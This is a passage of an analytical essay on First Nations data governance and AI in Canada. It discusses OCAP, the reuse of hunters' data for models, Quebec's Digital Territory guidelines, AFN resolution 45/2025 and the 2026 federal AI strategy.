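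Individual consent gives the hunters little control over how their data is reused. According to the Justice Institute of British Columbia's *Privacy and Confidentiality*, the federal rule requires an ethics board to review research that relies only on reused, non-identifiable information, but does not require the researchers to seek the participants' consent. The hunters agreed to a different study, and researchers do not have to ask them again before reusing their non-identifiable data.

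The team would first have to make sure the records are anonymous. The Government of Canada requires a low or very low risk that anyone could identify a person from the remaining details, and warns that the risk may be higher in a small area. If everyone knows whose cabin stands on a certain lake, the cabin's coordinates identify the family. The team could make the locations less precise, which would protect the family but still show roughly where the nation hunts.

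Federal policy considers the community as well as the individual when researchers reuse data. Citing the policy's chapter on Indigenous research, York University (2023) tells researchers to engage with the community, as appropriate, if the data can be identified as coming from it. Data can still identify the nation after the hunters' names are removed.

Under OCAP, the First Nation would decide whether the project goes ahead, because it owns the collective record, including the combined data. It could also set conditions, such as requiring the team to train the model on a server the nation controls and to give the nation access to the predictions. The AFNQL's protocol also calls for a new agreement and a further ethics review for any use that the first agreement did not cover. Normally the hunters would have to consent again too, but the university destroyed the key, so the team may be unable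 to find them. The AFNQL suggests that researchers could consider the collective consent of local authorities in such cases.

The nation would need to settle the terms before training begins. If the nation later revokes the licence, the team can delete the hunting records within ten days, but the model will still contain patterns learned from them. The AFNQL's 2014 contract template makes the partners joint owners of data created during a project, but it does not mention trained models, and it is unclear whether a court would regard one as data. A careful agreement would say who owns the model and when the team must delete or retrain it.

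Relational ethics would still apply after the nation had agreed. The team would have to keep the records connected to the season, the place and the hunters' knowledge, and the hunters would continue to help decide how others use the model. They should also benefit in proportion to what they gave, perhaps through forecasts for their own use or roads that avoid the places where moose calve. If the predictions drew outside hunters into a valley where moose were already scarce, the team would have a duty to act, even if the contract allowed the use.

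The same duties would apply to the First Nation. Its council could approve the road for jobs, and OCAP would give an outsider no grounds to object, but a hunter might reply that the council had failed in its duties to the moose and the land. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne do not discuss such disputes. They write of balancing individual and collective interests but do not explain who decides when the two conflict, so the hunter and the council would have to settle the matter under their own nation's rules.

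## Quebec First Nations' AI guidelines and the reception of Gentelet's work

In 2021, Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne predicted that research ethics would become a model for governing digital data. The First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission (FNQLHSSC, or CSSSPNQL in French) has since used research ethics as a model for governing AI. The commission already had a toolbox on research with First Peoples. In 2024 it added a directory of texts on AI ethics, and in 2025 it published the Digital Territory position, a set of guidelines on digital technology and AI. Gentelet worked on all three with Nancy Gros-Louis McHugh, who manages the commission's research sector.

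### The toolbox and the directory

The toolbox, CSSSPNQL's *Boîte à outils des principes de la recherche en contexte autochtone*, collects peer-reviewed material that anyone may copy for non-commercial purposes. According to FNQLHSSC's *Update of the Toolbox of research principles in an Aboriginal context*, it is for decision makers in First Nations communities, and for researchers and students who want to learn how research works in an Indigenous setting. Gentelet edited the 2018 and 2021 editions with Gros-Louis McHugh and Suzy Basile, a professor of Indigenous studies at the Université du Québec en Abitibi-Témiscamingue. Part of the later edition, CSSSPNQL's *Entrevues avec des chercheurs du milieu universitaire* (2021), uses interviews with academics to give examples of collaboration with First Peoples. The interviews give band councils an idea of how such projects go, and supplement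 the 2014 research protocol, which sets out what a council may ask of a university.

The 2024 directory, which contains twelve pages of references, began as preparation for AI ethics guidelines that a working group was drafting for First Nations in Quebec. The University of Ottawa, whose AI + Society Initiative supported the project, presented the directory as the work of Gentelet and students at the university. The First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission credits ten people: Gentelet, Basile, four students and four of its own employees.

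The compilers put principles in the first half and practical policies and tools in the second. Within each half, they separate Canadian from international texts, and texts on Indigenous peoples from those on the general population. For Indigenous peoples in Canada, they list thirteen works on principles, none with "artificial intelligence" in its title, but only one practical tool, the 2014 research protocol.

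Titles are only a rough guide to a document's contents, and the compilers say the directory is not exhaustive. They also list a 2020 position paper by Jason Edward Lewis and the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group under international texts, although a Canadian research institute co-published it. Still, there was probably little else to find if ten people looking for practical guidance for Indigenous peoples in Canada ended up with a research protocol from 2014.

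Some of the general tools would be easy to adapt. The directory includes "Datasheets for Datasets", a 2021 article in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues propose that dataset creators document where the data came from and what they are suitable for. A First Nation could add a line for the community that authorized the collection and the date its permission ends.

### The Digital Territory position

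FNQLHSSC's *The Digital Territory of First Nations Quebec-Labrador* presents the shared views of a multidisciplinary working group. Obvia lists Gentelet and Gros-Louis McHugh as its authors, but also describes Gentelet as a member of the group who contributed to the guidelines. The document is therefore best read as a collective text, and is not good evidence of Gentelet's individual views, even where it agrees with her earlier work.

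The FNQLHSSC offers the guidelines to First Nations to use or adapt, and to governments, universities, AI developers and other partners as a reference. The Assembly of First Nations (AFN) states in its December 2025 resolution, *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, that the Assembly of First Nations Quebec-Labrador adopted the position set out in the guidelines. If so, the guidelines are voluntary but also represent the official view of the region's chiefs.

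The same resolution summarizes the position in eight themes: authorization, transparency, accountability, democratic participation, digital sovereignty, risk mitigation, benefit sharing, and the promotion of First Nations knowledge and culture. It does not reproduce the guidelines, but the position's roots in research ethics suggest roughly what each theme would require. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to build speech recognition for the Innu language from old recordings of elders, and a public health agency wants to use it to book appointments by telephone.

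Before starting, the company would need authorization from the community and from the elders or their families. Democratic participation would give other members a say in whether to build the system, which a signature from the band council might not. Risk mitigation would mean looking for likely failures in advance. For example, software trained on elders' voices may misunderstand teenagers and book them the wrong appointment.

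Transparency would require the company to disclose which recordings it used, and the agency to tell callers that they are talking to a machine. Under digital sovereignty, the community would control the recordings and perhaps the finished system, for instance by keeping both on its own server. Benefit sharing could mean payment, jobs or free use of the software. To promote First Nations knowledge and culture, the company might adapt the system for the local school. Accountability would require a named person at the agency to answer for mistakes and correct them. The agency could not leave all this to the company, because the agency would decide to use the system on patients.

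Authorization and digital sovereignty are close to the OCAP principles, and benefit sharing is close to the first CARE principle. Neither set lists democratic participation as a separate principle. Gentelet has long argued for it in her work on marginalized groups, though other members of the working group may have wanted it just as much.

The themes can also conflict. Publishing a full list of the recordings would serve transparency, but it might reveal that some contain ceremonies the community keeps private. A council could authorize a project that most members oppose. A community would then have to decide which theme takes priority, and a neighbouring community might decide differently.

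### The regional plan for information governance

The speech company would also need to know whom to ask. The FNQLHSSC's regional plan for information governance could eventually give it an office to contact. *Toward Information Governance by and for First Nations in Quebec* (Grantham and Plante, 2023) describes a regional centre that would help First Nations recover, manage and protect their information. The centre would belong to a Canada-wide network, for which the federal government announced funding in its 2021 budget.

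The plan has three phases. In the first, from 2022 to 2025, a team within the FNQLHSSC's research sector consults communities, works out how to govern the centre, and surveys how First Nations in Quebec currently manage their information. The survey includes an inventory that the centre can use to choose which data to recover first. The centre starts work gradually in the second phase and becomes fully operational in the third. Grantham and Plante give no dates for the later phases and leave the final decision to the chiefs.

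They do not mention AI, but the plan covers medical and school records, band lists, songs and stories, and knowledge of plants, animals and hunting grounds, all of which a developer could use to train a model. A regional centre could tell the speech company which communities the recordings came from, and perhaps hold the originals for a community that has no server.

The plan and the position therefore address different parts of the problem. Grantham and Plante mainly want to get information back from governments and institutions and to build the capacity to use it. The working group is concerned with how people inside and outside First Nations should build or use digital systems. Without the centre, a developer may find that nobody has time to deal with a request for authorization. The centre's staff would in turn have little guidance on requests about models, rather than databases, if the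 guidelines did not exist.

The plan has been slow to take shape. Grantham and Plante list a lack of recurrent funding, too few dedicated staff, and information systems that do not suit First Nations as obstacles. The First Nations Information Governance Centre submitted the underlying national strategy to the federal government in March 2020. More than five years later, in November 2025, the Assembly of First Nations' executive committee approved the resolution *Implementation of the First Nations Data Governance Strategy* (2025), seconded by Chief Chantal Kistabish of Pikogan in Quebec. This suggests that putting the strategy into practice still needed a political push.

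### The AFN resolution

The most prominent response to the Digital Territory position so far is Assembly of First Nations resolution 45/2025, which the chiefs adopted by consensus in Ottawa on 3 December 2025. Chief Jennifer Brake of Qalipu First Nation in Newfoundland moved it and Chief Ira McArthur of Pheasant Rump Nakota First Nation in Saskatchewan seconded it, so interest extended beyond Quebec. The resolution cites the position in one of its sixteen recitals and does not name Gentelet.

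The chiefs say they acted because outside researchers have taken First Nations knowledge and data for profit and given little back, and because some people have used data without permission to make products that misrepresent First Nations languages and culture. They are also concerned about the water and electricity that data centres use. They see benefits too, such as medical research and cultural preservation, and ask for dedicated federal funding for First Nations-led AI projects to revitalize languages.

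The resolution directs the AFN's Chiefs Committee on Languages to work with other committees on a national strategy for AI and First Nations data by December 2026. It also calls on the AFN to send the federal government a policy with strict regulations in line with OCAP. These regulations should make the creation and operation of AI systems transparent, guarantee compensation for the use of First Nations data and knowledge, promote responsible sharing of knowledge and culture, and secure data and digital sovereignty.

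The chiefs also want the federal government to obtain free, prior and informed consent from First Nations before it uses AI in ways that may affect them. They single out essential services such as Non-Insured Health Benefits, a federal program that provides extra health coverage to First Nations and Inuit, and Jordan's Principle, under which First Nations children should get the services they need without delay.

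The Assembly of First Nations' *2025 SCA Draft On time Resolutions* (2025) called on the Government of Canada to develop strict regulations with First Nations and to implement them. In the final version, First Nations write the policy themselves and the AFN submits it. This gives First Nations control of the text, which fits OCAP better. However, the final version no longer directly calls on Canada to implement those regulations, only to ensure that any AI regulations respect First Nations' autonomy.

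All four requirements for regulation resemble themes in the Digital Territory position, and the demand for consent resembles a fifth, authorization. Some of the wording may come from the position, but the Assembly of First Nations (AFN) had been making similar arguments for some time. It had already sent a parliamentary committee its objections to Bill C-27, the government's package of privacy and AI legislation, citing First Nations' right to data sovereignty. In August 2025, National Chief Cindy Woodhouse Nepinak asked governments to work with First Nations as equal partners on the design and use of AI, including on OCAP (Assembly of First Nations, 2025). The resolution therefore shows that chiefs across Canada found the Quebec text worth citing, but it doesn't show that the text changed their views.

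It is not yet clear whether the AFN will have its national strategy by the deadline. The chiefs meet in Ottawa from 8 to 10 December 2026. *Assembly of First Nations Special Chiefs Assembly Opens This Week* (Bennett, 2026) lists the meeting's subjects as economic development, funding disparities, child welfare and First Nations rights. AI could come up under First Nations rights.

### The federal AI strategy

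The federal government finished first. Its earlier attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had lapsed in January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada Federal Government Releases Refreshed National AI Strategy*. The government then consulted the public and convened a task force of 28 experts, on which the AFN had no representative. It launched the resulting strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

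*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) devotes one page to Indigenous leadership in AI. The government acknowledges that AI harms fall disproportionately on Indigenous peoples, among others. It promises to support Indigenous self-determination over how people build and use AI in Indigenous contexts, and raises the possibility of shared standards for training AI on Indigenous data. A developer who wanted to use the Innu recordings might one day have to meet such standards, but the strategy does not specify who would write them.

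The page's one concrete commitment is to support Indigenous-led AI projects that strengthen culture and languages. This partly meets the chiefs' request for language funding, but the government names no amount. On the next page, it promises 50 million dollars to help Canadian creators use AI. OCAP, consent from First Nations and compensation for their data do not appear in the strategy.

The government's plans for data are harder to reconcile with the resolution. The government calls data a "strategic national asset" and complains that innovators cannot access much of what governments hold. It plans to spend 100 million dollars linking health datasets and another 100 million extending a platform for hospital data to five more provinces. These datasets will presumably contain information about First Nations patients that their nations regard as collectively theirs. The government promises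 strong privacy protections, but these would not give the nations a say over the data.

A success story in the strategy raises the same issue. The Government of Canada praises work with Okaki, a company that provides electronic medical records for all First Nations in Alberta. Control of those records would be one of the first things to settle under OCAP. The First Nations may well have it, but the government does not mention who does.

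The AFN can still influence how the federal government carries out the strategy, because the government has promised to keep reviewing and updating it. A finished First Nations policy would give the AFN specific terms to ask for, such as a First Nations veto over the use of their members' records in the linked health data.

### Scholarly reception

The 2024 directory includes the 2021 article by Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne, but this is weak evidence of the article's reception because Gentelet helped compile the directory. A University of Ottawa thesis by La Rose Gauthier (2024) is better evidence of wider interest in the subject. La Rose Gauthier examines the self-determination of Indigenous peoples in Canada in relation to AI, as well as the main documents that offer ethical guidance on AI. The argument relies on grounded normativity, the idea that a people's ethics grow out of its long relationship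 with its land.

This has much in common with relational ethics as Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne describe it, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence. The term "grounded normativity" comes from the Dene political theorist Glen Coulthard, and Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne also took their central ideas from Indigenous scholars. The thesis dates from December 2024, before the Digital Territory position came out, so it cannot be a response to the guidelines.

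### Can voluntary guidelines work?

A company can ignore the Digital Territory position without penalty. The FNQLHSSC writes that the guidelines "are not being imposed" and offers them as tools to use or adapt freely. The AFN's chiefs evidently thought guidelines were not enough, since they asked for strict regulations within the same year.

It makes sense to let First Nations adapt the guidelines because each nation governs its own data. A regional commission that imposed one set of rules would be making a decision that belongs to the nations. Grantham and Plante stress local autonomy in the information governance plan, and the AFN's chiefs state that a national AI strategy should not hinder regional or local approaches. The same guidelines can be a starting point for a community that wants a language app as soon as possible and for one that does not want any recordings to leave its territory.

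This does not justify letting developers choose which guidelines to follow. The position is voluntary for them because the FNQLHSSC has no power to make it binding. The commission also says it wants to build lasting relationships, and that prospect may persuade a developer who needs something from the community. The speech company needs Innu speakers to test its system, and the health agency needs patients willing to use it. As with the research protocols, this has little influence on a company that can get its data online.

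First Nations can make the guidelines binding on a particular company by writing them into a contract. Governments could apply them more widely by making compliance a condition of public funding, as the federal research agencies did with their ethics policy. The federal strategy includes 700 million dollars to give smaller companies affordable computing power. The federal government could require any company that wants to use this computing power for a system trained on First Nations data to show that the nations concerned have agreed. The strategy contains no such condition, and Canada would need legislation to impose one on foreign companies with their own data centres.

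Even a binding contract requires someone to draft it and check that the company complies. A band council without a data officer would struggle to do either, and the lack of recurrent funding that Grantham and Plante describe makes it hard to hire one.
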